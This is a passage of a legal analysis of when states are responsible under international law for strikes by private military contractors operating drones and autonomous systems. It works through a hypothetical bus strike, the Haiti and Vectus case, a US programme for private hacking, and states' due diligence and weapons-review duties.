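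Proving a breach also requires deciding which body of law applies. Human Rights Watch says at least some of the strikes appear to be deliberate extrajudicial killings, and the UN human rights office has warned that they could be targeted killings inconsistent with human rights law. Outside an armed conflict, police may kill only when necessary to protect life. If the fighting is intense enough and the gangs organised enough to count as an armed conflict, Haiti may attack the gangs' fighters but must still take precautions to protect everyone around them. An attack on a party where children were collecting presents is hard to defend under either body of law.

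Unlike the families who sued over Abu Ghraib, she might find a court that can hear a case against the state. Haiti has accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which can order a government to investigate and to compensate victims. She would normally have to try Haiti's own courts first, unless she could show that they offered no effective remedy.

### What the American licence shows

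The senior US diplomat in Haiti has confirmed that the State Department licensed Vectus to export defence services to the country. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* describes this more loosely as a licence to conduct the operations. An export licence lets a company provide a military service abroad that American law would otherwise forbid. It does not hire the company to act for the United States, and the International Law Commission does not consider permission under general regulation enough for Article 5 to apply.

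The licence shows that American officials knew Vectus intended to provide military services in Haiti and approved it. Issuing the licence was an act of the United States, even though the strikes were not. The licence application could also be useful evidence against Haiti, because an applicant normally has to describe the services it will provide. If Vectus told the State Department that its own staff would fly armed drones, that would help settle the dispute about who flew them. Whether the United States broke a duty of its own by approving the export is a separate question from attribution.

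American officials have given accounts of their contact with Vectus that are hard to reconcile. A State Department official told Reuters in July 2026 that the United States had no oversight of the company's operations (Morland, 2026, *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince’s security firm*). A week later Colonel Justin Gorkowski, who helps lead a Pentagon team overseeing the Gang Suppression Force, told Congress there was informal coordination "at all levels of command" with Vectus and the task force. He expected to formalise it, starting with a task force officer in the joint operations centre.

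Both statements may be accurate, since officers can exchange information with a company without supervising it. Gorkowski also said that the operations did not overlap at the time. On that evidence, the United States neither instructed nor controlled the strikes. That would change if American officers began to supply targets or approve attacks from the shared centre, so a claimant would want to know when the new arrangement started and who could call off a strike. Gorkowski also called the task force "a tremendous partner", but such praise does not amount to the United States adopting the strikes as its own conduct.

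He told the hearing that he was unaware of specific civilian death tolls, and another official said the government relied on human rights organisations for casualty reports. Their testimony makes it harder to argue that the United States was running the campaign. But a congressman read out the numbers of dead children and adults at the hearing, so officials could hardly claim afterwards that they did not know.

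### Congo, Mali and Ukraine

Prince's contractors have also worked in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Morland. Press reports describe foreign contractors operating drones for the Congolese army in its war against M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, though in much less detail than the accounts from Haiti. The routes to attribution would be the same, and a contractor who took each target from an army officer would be acting on the state's instructions. Breach would be the main difference, because the war against M23 is an armed conflict and a strike on its fighters may be lawful. A claimant would have to concentrate on harm to civilians and the care taken to avoid it. As far as is publicly known, people pilot these drones, although the reports include little about the software.

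In Mali the dispute is about who commands the crews. The army flies Turkish-made drones, which can follow a planned route automatically, but a remote crew chooses the target and releases the weapon. Russia's Africa Corps fights alongside the army and has used its own aircraft. A strike that a Malian officer orders from a Malian control room is Mali's act, while a strike by a Russian crew on Russian orders would be Russia's if Africa Corps is a Russian organ. The difficult case is a Russian crew that attacks at the request of a Malian officer. Under Article 6, Mali alone would be responsible only if Russian commanders could not refuse the request or call the aircraft back. Ownership of the aircraft matters much less than that power.

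Ukraine's government lets businesses form air-defence groups, coordinated by the armed forces, to protect their own sites from Russian drones and missiles. Business owners may defend their workers but have no general right to shoot down aircraft, so the government's authorisation makes a strong case for attributing the groups' conduct to Ukraine under Article 5. If a crew fired against orders and brought down a civilian aircraft, the act would probably still be attributable to Ukraine under Article 7. Ukraine might have a defence on breach, for example if the crew had reasonably mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

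These groups may use more autonomy than the pilots in Haiti do. With some Ukrainian interceptor drones, a pilot selects the target and the drone can then home in on it by itself in the last seconds. It is unclear how many of the private groups have such interceptors.

### The American programme for private hacking

In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that allows private companies to hack foreign criminal groups for the US government. This arrangement is almost the reverse of the one in Haiti, because the government put the companies' authority in writing and published most of the terms. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows approved companies to secretly enter computer systems to collect information. They may also disrupt or destroy data, networks and equipment that those networks control.

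Two directors run the programme, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review each proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum leaves open whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

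To take part, a company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments, which can require a bond of at least $1 million. The company forfeits the bond if it breaks the contract. If it discovers that an operation has exceeded its limits, for instance by entering an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report the error. Officials had 60 days to write the detailed procedures, and some of the rules are in a classified annex. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that the programme's success will depend on details the memorandum lacks.

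The law firm Wiley explains in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that the programme does not permit companies to "hack back", meaning to retaliate against hackers on their own initiative. This limit has a basis in an American criminal statute, which makes it an offence to enter a computer without authorisation but exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum describes the programme in almost the same words as this exemption. A company can therefore avoid prosecution in the United States because it is doing the government's work, which also helps to make its conduct abroad attributable to the government.

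Suppose Company B receives approval to wipe a fraud gang's files from a rented server in another country, and it also destroys a hospital's appointment records stored there. If the company had acted without approval, the other country could complain only that the United States had failed to prevent the harm. The approval makes the case fit Article 5 closely, because breaking into foreign systems to disrupt criminals is law enforcement, an official instrument and a contract gave the company the power to do it, and the company was using that power when it wiped the server. Under Article 7, it would not matter that the approval covered only the gang's files.

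The United States could object that a presidential memorandum is not a statute. That objection seems weak, since the memorandum relies on the President's legal powers and directs departments to exercise theirs. The other country could also use Article 8, because written direction for each operation is the kind of evidence that claimants in the leading cases lacked. Article 5 would still be safer for the claim about the hospital's records, because under Article 8 the United States might argue that destroying them went beyond its instructions.

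Not everything a participating company does would be attributable to the state. The company may also sign commercial agreements with private clients, who pass it information about threats, and it remains free to do other lawful defensive work. If it kept attacking the gang for a bank after the government had refused permission, it would be difficult to say that it was exercising public authority. The foreign government would see the same company, and perhaps the same tools, whether or not the attack had been permitted, and it might be unable to obtain the record of the refusal.

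The rule for choosing targets carries another risk because it requires American officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That assumption does not bind other states. If a supposed gang turned out to be a unit of an intelligence service, the United States would have interfered with another government's systems, and the company's private status would do little to protect the United States from responsibility.

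The memorandum does not describe hacking software that selects its own targets, so it is unknown how autonomous these operations will be. It directs the centre that manages the programme to streamline its work with automation where appropriate, which could mean anything from sorting paperwork to preparing proposed attacks. Officials under both directors would still have to deal with each proposal before an operation began, and their approval would be an act of the United States even if they had barely read the proposal. It is less clear what they would have approved if the company then released a program that selected which machines to enter without human input.

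## Applying the rules when a contractor runs an autonomous system, 2025 and 2026

The same difficulty arises in the bus case. Officials in State A's government may have approved something before the attack, but neither they nor anyone at Company B chose the bus. Whether the strike is State A's act depends on what the officials approved, so deciding the case requires more facts.

Assume that Company B organises its crews in teams under a commander and also works for other clients. Its software gives every vehicle a score between 0 and 1 according to how closely it resembles a military truck, and the drone attacks anything that scores at or above a set threshold. It scores the bus too high, and 11 passengers die. State A's part could take four forms:

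- An officer in State A's air force approves each launch.
- State A's defence ministry sets the zone and the type of target, and Company B decides when to fly.
- The ministry pays Company B and asks it to cut the rebels' supplies, and the company decides everything else.
- The ministry sets the zone and target type and orders Company B to keep the threshold at 0.80, but a technician at the company lowers it to 0.60 to find more trucks.

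No international court appears to have ruled on facts like these, so the table shows whether each rule would probably attribute the strike to State A.

| Rule | Officer approves each launch | A sets zone and target type | A gives an aim and money | Technician lowers the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, state organ | Not the strike itself, but the approval is A's act | Not the strike itself, but the choice of zone and type is A's act | Not the strike itself, but the hiring is A's act | Not the strike itself, but A's orders and any failure to check on B are its acts |
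| Article 5, empowered company | Yes, if A's law let B use force | Yes, if A's law let B use force | Yes, if A's law let B use force | Yes, if A's law let B use force |
| Article 7, disobedience | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Keeps the strike A's act if Article 5 applies |
| Article 8, instructions | Yes | Probably | No | Doubtful |
| Article 8, effective control | Probably | Doubtful | No | Only if A was supervising the flights |
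| Overall control | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |
| Article 11, adoption | Only if A later claims the strike | Only if A later claims the strike | Only if A later claims the strike | Only if A later claims the strike |

Company B is unlikely to be a state organ. According to the Lieber Institute's *Justice and Accountability in the Era of Modern Mercenarism*, governments seldom incorporate contractors into their armed forces, partly because they want to be able to deny involvement. But the officer who approves the launch is a state organ, and the families can challenge his approval as careless if he knew how often the software confused buses with trucks. They can't argue that he approved the attack on the bus, because the drone had not detected the bus when he approved the launch.

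The result under Article 5 is the same in every version because it depends on State A's law. The families should therefore look for a statute or decree that allowed the ministry to delegate the use of force to the contractor before they argue about control.

The technician's case is the hardest under Article 8. He was still hunting trucks for State A in the zone it had chosen, which suggests that the strike was incidental to the mission. But he broke an order meant to prevent this kind of mistake. His disobedience would not matter if State A's officers were supervising the flights closely enough to have effective control, but it probably would if they had only sent one written order and read a weekly summary.

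Suppose a spokesman for State A announces that "our forces" have destroyed a rebel truck, and reporters then find that the strike hit the bus. State A would seem to have a weak argument that it adopted only an attack on a truck, because there was only one strike and the spokesman claimed it.

### What the threshold controls

The software's error rates help to show how much depended on the technician. Suppose Company B tests both settings on the same traffic:

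| | Threshold of 0.80 | Added by lowering it | Threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles flagged | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Military trucks | 92 | 58 | 150 |
| Civilian vehicles | 8 | 42 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 makes the system flag 58 more military trucks and 42 more civilian vehicles. At 0.80 the drones attack more than 11 trucks for every civilian vehicle, but the extra attacks hit fewer than three trucks for every two civilian vehicles. At 0.80, 92 per cent of the flags are right, and at 0.60, 75 per cent are, so the error rate can't be read from the threshold itself. An official who orders a setting without asking for the test results doesn't know how many mistakes he is accepting.

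The bus's score matters more than either rate. If the drone's log shows 0.71, the drone would not have attacked the bus under State A's order. If it shows 0.86, the drone would have attacked at either setting, so State A could not blame the deaths on the technician's disobedience and would be in much the same position as if he had left the setting alone. If nobody can recover the log, the figures support State A's case, because 42 of the 50 (84 per cent) civilian vehicles that the software flags at 0.60 scored below 0.80.

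Other choices affect the outcome as much as the threshold does. If the zone contained twice as much civilian traffic and the same number of military trucks, the software would make about 16 mistakes instead of eight at the same threshold of 0.80. A ministry that sets the threshold but leaves Company B to decide where, when and against whom to fly therefore controls how cautious the software is, but not the operation. A ministry that makes all those other decisions probably controls the operation even if a technician changes the threshold.

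The threshold is more useful for proving a breach. If the ministry itself had chosen 0.60 after seeing these results, that choice would be State A's act under Article 4, and State A would have to explain why 58 more trucks justified attacking 42 more civilian vehicles.

The same figures would be weaker evidence against an individual commander. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points to the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Blaškić* appeal, which required information that put a superior on notice of offences. The judges held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". A commander who knew that eight flags in 100 were wrong knew of a risk, but not necessarily of a crime. The Rome Statute's standard for military commanders is broader, so a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could still try to rely on the figures.

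### Whether an order given before launch can be specific enough

When State A sets the zone and target type, its last decision may come hours or weeks before the strike. The families would have to show that this earlier order was an instruction to carry out the operation that killed the passengers.

A broad order can make a contractor's attack easier to attribute to the state. In a Ukrainian test in 2024, ten autonomous drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says in the article that his side simply launches the drones and knows that "everything will be dead" in the zone it has chosen. If a ministry gave a contractor an order like that, it would cover a bus inside the zone, and State A could hardly claim that the company had exceeded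 its instructions. Attribution would be harder if the ministry had ordered an attack only on one regiment's fuel trucks, because hitting the bus would be further from what it asked for.

State A's responsibility therefore depends largely on how much the company decides between the order and the strike. The United States would not have been responsible for the contras' abuses even if it had selected their targets, because a contra who murdered a farmer made that choice himself. A drone compares each vehicle it detects with its target description. If State A wrote that description and the software follows it, nobody makes a new decision between the order and the attack. This is a good reason to treat the order as more specific than if a ministry had given it to a militia in the same words.

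That argument has a limit, because the software could not act on the words "military truck" alone. Company B had to choose pictures of such trucks, then train and test the system to recognise them. If the ministry supplied the pictures or approved the tests, much of that work is State A's own. But if the system attacked the bus because the company's training data did not match the ministry's instruction, State A can argue that it asked for attacks on trucks and that the company's product did something else.

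The length of an order also affects whether it concerns a particular operation. An order for a half-hour flight along a road that State A's officers have just surveyed clearly does. A standing order to search the city for six months looks more like the general support that the International Court of Justice found insufficient in 1986. The Court requires instructions or control for each operation, but has never had to decide whether six months of autonomous flights are one operation or several hundred.

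Malik and colleagues warn that the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. They argue that existing law does not solve this problem and that the rules on commanders' guilt make it worse. The state's own responsibility is easier to establish if a military unit fields the system, because the authorisation is then the act of a state organ. The same reasoning applies to the ministry's order in the bus case, but if Company B's flight manager gave the authorisation, the families would still have to connect it to the ministry.

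### What could prove control over software

The families in the bus case would need records to show who controlled the drones, and State A or Company B would hold most of those records.

The contract shows only what State A was entitled to do. A clause that lets the ministry direct every flight is weak evidence of actual control if the ministry never directed any.

Contract terms can also give the supplier control over the client. The US Defense Department wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's technology for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic resisted. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) reports that the department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and argues that procurement agreements now work as de facto regulation of military force. If Company B's terms forbid its client to set the threshold below 0.80, those terms are evidence that Company B controlled the setting.

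A precise target list is better evidence of an instruction. A ministry that sends the number plates of 40 trucks has given an instruction about each vehicle, so attribution is simple if it listed the bus by mistake. If Company B proposes the list and an official signs it within two minutes, the signature is still an instruction. The speed helps the families' case, because it suggests that nobody checked the targets.

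The rights to update the software show who controlled the version that flew. If Company B can install a new version overnight, the ministry's tests in March prove little about a drone that attacked in May. If the ministry must approve each update, its approval connects State A to the changes. The families would want the version history because it could show that an update had made the software worse at recognising buses.

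Live access to the drones' video is stronger evidence of knowledge than of control. An officer who has watched the drones hit civilian vehicles cannot later say that he had no warning. The company can also limit what the ministry sees. RUSI argues that the main business of private military companies has shifted from security services to capability and control of data. A ministry that sees only Company B's summaries may depend on the company for its knowledge of its own war, which is poor evidence that the ministry was in charge.

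A stop command seems to be the best evidence. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, the operator of some Ukrainian drone swarms sets a zone, orders strikes and can abort the mission. The swarm decides when each bomber acts, based on distance, battery power and munitions.

If State A had such a command but never used it, whether it exercised control would depend on why. An officer who watched 300 flights, could have stopped any of them and saw no reason to was arguably exercising control each time. If nobody was on duty, State A had only the potential for control, which the International Court of Justice found insufficient in 1986.

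If the command could not have worked, State A did not have even that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Suppose the drone dives six seconds after it flags a vehicle, and the video reaches the officer two seconds late, leaving him four seconds to recognise that the vehicle is a bus and press the button. Records of drills would be better evidence than the existence of the button, because they would show whether anyone can do that in time.

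State A's unused power to stop the drones can matter even if it does not prove that State A controlled Company B. If the officer saw the bus in time and did nothing, his failure to act was State A's own conduct under Article 4. A stop command that was too slow to save the bus may still have been quick enough to ground the fleet the next morning, so the unused power would count for more if the drones hit another bus that week.

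Investigators could use logs to answer many of these questions. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's article on swarms, recommends records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A good record would show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, when each step happened and whether the system revised its conclusion. But it can't show that the sensor data was true. Oktenli imagines an enemy who feeds a swarm slightly false data for weeks, so that its records stay orderly while its model of its surroundings becomes wrong.

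The log may also not show who authorised the flight. Malik and colleagues find strong technical evidence about the origin of the Stuxnet worm but no public record of which unit or commander authorised it. They also cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which says that tracing an operation to a government's own computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. A family that recovered the drone from the wreck of the bus could likewise have excellent evidence about the software but none about the ministry's role.

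### Where a swarm's design puts the decision

With a swarm, somebody also chooses before the launch how the drones will combine their separate readings into one action. Oktenli describes three patterns from the war in Ukraine. Small teams attack only when every drone's own threshold is met, and there is a record of people confirming each step. In large distributed operations, success depends on enough drones reaching their targets, so the conduct of any one drone reveals little about whether the operation was lawful. In some Russian strike packages, one drone leads and the others follow, which makes the decision easy to find but passes any error on to every follower.

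The rule for combining the drones' readings can greatly affect how often they attack by mistake. Suppose Company B flies three drones together, and each misreads a bus one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that they attack the bus is 0.1 per cent when all three must agree and about 27 per cent when any of them may attack on its own reading. If two follow a leader, the chance is 10 per cent, and all three may dive. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, the engineer who chose the rule may have affected the risk to the bus more than the technician who set the threshold.

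Oktenli concludes that lawyers should examine this rule in the legal review that states must carry out before using a new weapon, and that the reviewer should be able to identify where a human makes a judgment in each mode of operation. This advice suits an army that commissions its own swarm, but it is harder to apply to a company that designed one years ago and sells it to several governments. An engineer who chose the rule before State A became a customer cannot have been following State A's instructions, so the families would have to rely on State A's decision to accept the product.

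Asaf Lubin, a law professor who studies private security companies, argues that the industry's international code of conduct should impose obligations at that earlier stage, when companies design such tools, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Broke the Code* (2025). An industry code would not make the engineer's choice attributable to State A, but it could give a ministry a standard to write into the contract.

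*PMSCs meet AI-driven swarm drones* (Štandekar, 2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict & Security Law, considers military companies and swarms together and calls the resulting accountability issues "paradigm-shifting". The bus case supports that description more on questions of evidence than on questions of law. The 2001 articles provide an answer in all four versions, and autonomy sometimes makes the answer easier, as when software follows the ministry's description without anyone making a new choice. The bigger change is that an engineer may settle the important question long before there is a client, and the company may hold the only record of that decision.

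### A broader reading of Article 5

*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* (2026), an article in a University of California, Davis, law journal, is more critical of the existing tests. It argues that complete dependence and effective control do not fit modern relationships between states and military companies and let states use such companies with impunity. It relies instead on Article 5, arguing that the article, properly interpreted, makes a state responsible whenever it employs a company to carry out functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. It calls this the "inherent-to-state" standard and regards it as already part of customary law.

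Under this reading, the strike would be State A's act in all four versions of the bus case, because attacking vehicles with armed drones is about as governmental as a function can be. State A would be responsible even where the ministry supplied only an aim and money, or where the technician ignored the ministry's order. The families would need to prove what State A hired Company B to do, but they would not need a target list or a stop command.

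The reading in *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* is hard to reconcile with the text, because the International Law Commission kept the reference to national law despite Japan's objection. The paper draws on treaties, tribunal decisions and the commentary for support, but a court that adopted its reading would have to explain what the reference to law adds if the nature of the task is enough by itself. Maddocks acknowledged this problem more openly when she proposed removing the reference.

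The claim of impunity is also too strong. An officer who approves every launch would probably make State A responsible under the current tests. *Private Military Companies and State Responsibility* (Lehnardt, 2007) argued that fears of foreign policy by proxy were only partly justified, because a state cannot escape responsibility merely by hiring a private actor. The newer article is right about the ministry that pays a contractor and does not supervise it. This is a serious defect in the tests, because a client strengthens its defence by taking less care.

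The standard would also need to distinguish governmental work from ordinary supply. Company B's pilots and the technician who sets the threshold do governmental work because they help decide whom the drones attack, while an engineer who improves the battery provides ordinary supply. The engineer who trains the software to recognise trucks is harder to classify, particularly if the software also counts traffic for a city council.

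### Four ways to change the rules

States could also agree on a different test for military companies without rewriting the general law. Under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility, special rules of international law take precedence over the Articles, and *Special Rules of Attribution* discusses this provision as a basis for rules about whose conduct counts as a state's.

One option is to apply overall control to companies. This would help most in the technician's case, because State A would be responsible for an organised company whose operations it helped to plan, even when an employee disobeyed. It would not cover the ministry that gives only an aim and money, since *Tadić* required more than that. This gap is the best argument against the change, because a ministry worried about being sued could stop choosing zones, withdraw its liaison officers and leave everything to Company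 B. It would escape responsibility by supervising less, and the drones would probably kill more people.

A presumption of attribution avoids that incentive. Once the families proved that Company B was using force under a contract with State A, the strike would count as State A's act unless the government proved otherwise, for instance by showing that Company B was operating the drone for another client. Virginski (2024) suggests a stronger rule for international armed conflicts, under which companies would be treated as personnel of the state that employs them. Either rule would put the burden of proof on the party with the records. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice let a claimant rely more freely on inference when another state's control of its territory kept the evidence out of reach. But in 2007 the court did not shift the burden of proof to Serbia, although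 Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's papers.

A presumption would still require proof of the contract, and a government could avoid it by keeping the relationship informal, as Russia did with Wagner. Even in Haiti, where the company's presence is well known, its contract is obscure. The presumption would therefore be most effective against governments that document their arrangements.

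Strict liability would remove the need to prove a breach or argue about the threshold for one. Malik and colleagues cite Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would hold states, rather than individuals, responsible for harm by autonomous weapons. Strict liability alone would not make State A liable for harm caused by Company B. The rule would also have to cover states that hire others to operate these systems, just as the 1972 convention on damage by space objects covers states that hire others to launch them.

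Making a state pay for all its drones' mistakes, but only for its human pilots' careless ones, could encourage it to use the more dangerous weapon. Suppose pilots wrongly attack 12 civilian vehicles in every 100 strikes, and drones wrongly attack eight. State A may still save money by using pilots, because it would not have to pay for all their mistakes. Governments could remove that incentive by paying for every mistaken strike, whether by a pilot or a drone, but that would change the law for all their weapons, and they are much less likely to agree to it.

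Company B could also have to pay. Opinio Juris' *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies Compared to Other Privatisation* (2026) compares suppliers of military AI with social media companies that govern speech, and describes a need in both fields to look beyond international law's state-centred tools. A company that had to insure every strike would have its own reason to keep the threshold high. It might also charge State A for the insurance, which would at least put a price on the risk in the contract.

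The most direct fix is to ban states from delegating strikes to companies. State A's own officials would then commit a breach by signing the contract, and the families would not need to prove instructions, control or empowerment. Lubin questions whether states should outsource some sovereign functions at all, and Virginski also suggests outlawing military companies in international armed conflicts. A government might try to comply with the ban by ordering an officer to press the launch button. That would be poor supervision, but it would also turn the case into the version in which attribution is easiest.

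The main obstacle to the ban is that it would need the consent of states that use such companies. The November 2026 review conference on conventional weapons was not a promising sign. By its mid-point, 98 states supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia then refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. A ban that also restricted contractors would give Russia and the United States another reason to object.

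Some improvements do not need a treaty. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable harm, and the body could question the people who reviewed the operation. Of the six democratic oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. They designed the rule for a state's own weapons, but a parliament could extend it to contractors' drones. This would create a dated record of what the ministry had approved, which the families lack in most versions of the case, but it would not make the strike on the bus an act of State A.

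## What states owe when the contractor's act is not theirs, 2008 to 2026

Even if the families in the bus case cannot attribute Company B's strike to State A, they can still argue that State A broke a duty of its own, for example by letting the drones fly after a warning or by never investigating the deaths. Attribution is simple for such a claim because the people who failed to act were officials, and Article 4 attributes their omissions to the state. The families might also have a claim against State C, the company's home state, or against a government that helped State A.

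Four duties matter most:

| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence under human rights law | A state with jurisdiction over the victims, and arguably the company's home state | Officials know, or should know, of a real risk to life | Reasonable measures existed and officials did not take them |
| Ensuring respect for the Geneva Conventions | Every state | A foreseeable violation in an armed conflict | The state encouraged the violation, or did too little with the influence it had |
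| Weapons review (Article 36 of Additional Protocol I) | Parties to the protocol | The study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon | The state held no review, or an inadequate one |
| Not assisting a wrong (Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility) | A state that helps another state | Help given with knowledge of the circumstances | The other state committed a wrongful act and the help contributed significantly to it |

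### Due diligence under human rights law

Due diligence requires a state to make a reasonable effort, but not to succeed. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out the principle in 1988, in the case of Manfredo Velásquez, a student who disappeared in Honduras. It held that a private person's crime can make a state responsible if the state did not take reasonable care to prevent the crime or respond to it.

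Most cases depend on what officials knew. In a 1998 case about a London teacher who shot a pupil and killed the boy's father, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person. Nobody could have identified the bus passengers in advance, so a 2004 judgment about a rubbish tip in Istanbul is more useful to their families. Two years after experts warned the authorities that methane might explode there, an explosion killed 39 people. The court held Turkey responsible because a state must regulate dangerous activities, including by licensing and supervising them. Flying armed drones over a city is at least as dangerous as running a rubbish tip, and State A's own test results could serve as the warning.

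State A would also find it hard to claim to be a bystander, because it hired the company. In 1990 paramilitaries abducted 43 people from the Colombian village of Pueblo Bello. Six were found dead and the others never returned. The Inter-American Court found Colombia responsible in 2006 without finding that the army had ordered the attack. Colombia had encouraged civilians to form armed self-defence groups, and the court reasoned that a state which creates such a danger must work harder to contain it. The same reasoning would apply to a government that gives a company control of armed drones.

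After the strike, State A still has a duty to investigate, which means obtaining the drone's log before Company B overwrites it. The American military could not tell reporters whether AI had assisted the strike that killed al-Rawi. If a state has accepted a human rights duty to investigate, that inability could itself be evidence of a breach, because the state chose to use the system without keeping adequate records. The United States, however, has long denied that its main human rights treaty applies to its conduct abroad.

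State C's position is less certain because the victims lived outside its territory. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life abroad. The committee's comments are not binding, and some governments reject this one. Even if a court accepted it, the families would have to show what State C knew about the drones. An export licence like the one Vectus Global received for Haiti would be good evidence of that knowledge.

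### How the Montreux Document divides the duties

The states that adopted the Montreux Document in 2008 included the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Iraq and Afghanistan. More than 50 now support it, but Russia does not. The document lists the operation of weapons systems among the services it covers, so Company B falls within it even if it employs no guards. It divides existing duties according to a state's relationship with the company:

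- The contracting state must not hire a company for tasks that humanitarian law reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. It must also do what it can to see that its contractors know the law and obey it.
- The territorial state must do what it can to make companies on its territory respect humanitarian law.
- The home state owes the same duty for companies of its nationality. If a company's main management is in a different country from its registration, the country of management counts as the home state.

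The rule on management matters for companies that register wherever it is convenient. If Company B has only a letterbox in State C and its directors work in State D, State D has the home state's duties.

All three kinds of state must prevent, investigate and remedy abuses, but they have different powers to do so. State A, as the client, can rewrite or cancel the contract. State C can withdraw a licence or prosecute the directors. A territorial state that has lost most of its capital city to gangs can do much less. Haiti is in that position, but it cannot rely too heavily on that excuse because it hired Vectus and so also has a client's powers.

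The document also recommends 73 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it. A state that ignores one of them has not necessarily broken the law, but the families could use the list to show what reasonable care looks like. The document says that a contracting state must make reparation for its contractors' violations when their conduct is attributable to the state. In other cases it refers to "effective remedies", which a state might provide by letting victims sue the company in court.

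### Ensuring respect for the Geneva Conventions

Article 1 of each Geneva Convention obliges states to respect the convention and to "ensure respect" for it. States broadly accept that this duty covers a government's own contractors, but they disagree about how far it applies to wars they are not fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that every state must use whatever influence it has to stop violations by others. The United States accepts that it must not encourage violations but denies any general duty to prevent them.

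A court can still decide a case on the narrower duty. The International Court of Justice relied on that duty in 1986 when it found that the United States had encouraged violations by giving the contras the manual on psychological warfare, although the contras' abuses were not American acts. If an official in State A's ministry wrote to Company B that it should worry less about traffic, the families could similarly use the letter as evidence that State A had encouraged violations.

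A German case shows how difficult the wider duty is to enforce. Two Yemenis whose relatives died in an American drone strike in 2012 wanted Germany to act against the use of Ramstein, an American air base on German soil that relays data for such flights. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if there is a sufficient connection with German authority and a serious danger of systematic violations. It found no such danger because the American view of who is a lawful target was still defensible. One strike on a bus would probably not meet that standard, but a series of strikes might if State C kept licensing the software updates.

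### Reviewing a weapon that the state does not own

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the American military has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, so claimants may have trouble finding out whether one took place.

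Contractors make it unclear when the duty to review a weapon begins. If State A buys drones, it has acquired a weapon and must review it. It should also have to review the drones if it buys flying hours from a company that owns them, although its lawyers could say that it acquired only a service. Article 36 covers the "adoption" of a means or method of warfare as well as its acquisition, and a government that has a company fight its war with certain drones has adopted them in any ordinary sense. If Article 36 did not apply, a state could avoid reviewing a weapon by leasing it with a crew.

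The more practical difficulty is that the reviewers need Company B to tell them what pictures it used to train the system and how often the system confused buses with trucks. The December 2025 draft from the expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". It did not cover what a state should do if its own supplier refuses to disclose information. A ministry could make access a condition of the contract. If it did not, the families could argue that the ministry had made a proper review impossible.

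The same draft said that states should review later changes that significantly affect how a system identifies, selects or attacks targets. A review of Company B's drones at a threshold of 0.80 would reveal little about how they perform at the technician's threshold of 0.60, and an overnight software update might therefore require a new review.

Reviewers must also decide what counts as part of the weapon. The expert group's final report in September 2026 made this harder by dropping functional integration from its description of an autonomous weapon. In EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari points out that sensors and data systems that are not weapons could then fall within the description, and become subject to mandatory review, merely because they can feed information to a weapon. He gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that could fire without the data. For a state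 that hires contractors, the broader wording could cover a private company's camera network. That would help the families if bad data from the network had sent the drone towards the bus, but a reviewer cannot realistically examine every source that might supply a target.

### Knowingly helping another state

Suppose State C's intelligence service gives State A live satellite images to guide Company B's drones, knowing that the drones keep hitting civilian vehicles. Under Article 16, State C is responsible for its assistance if it knew the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also have been unlawful if State C had committed it. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in 2007.

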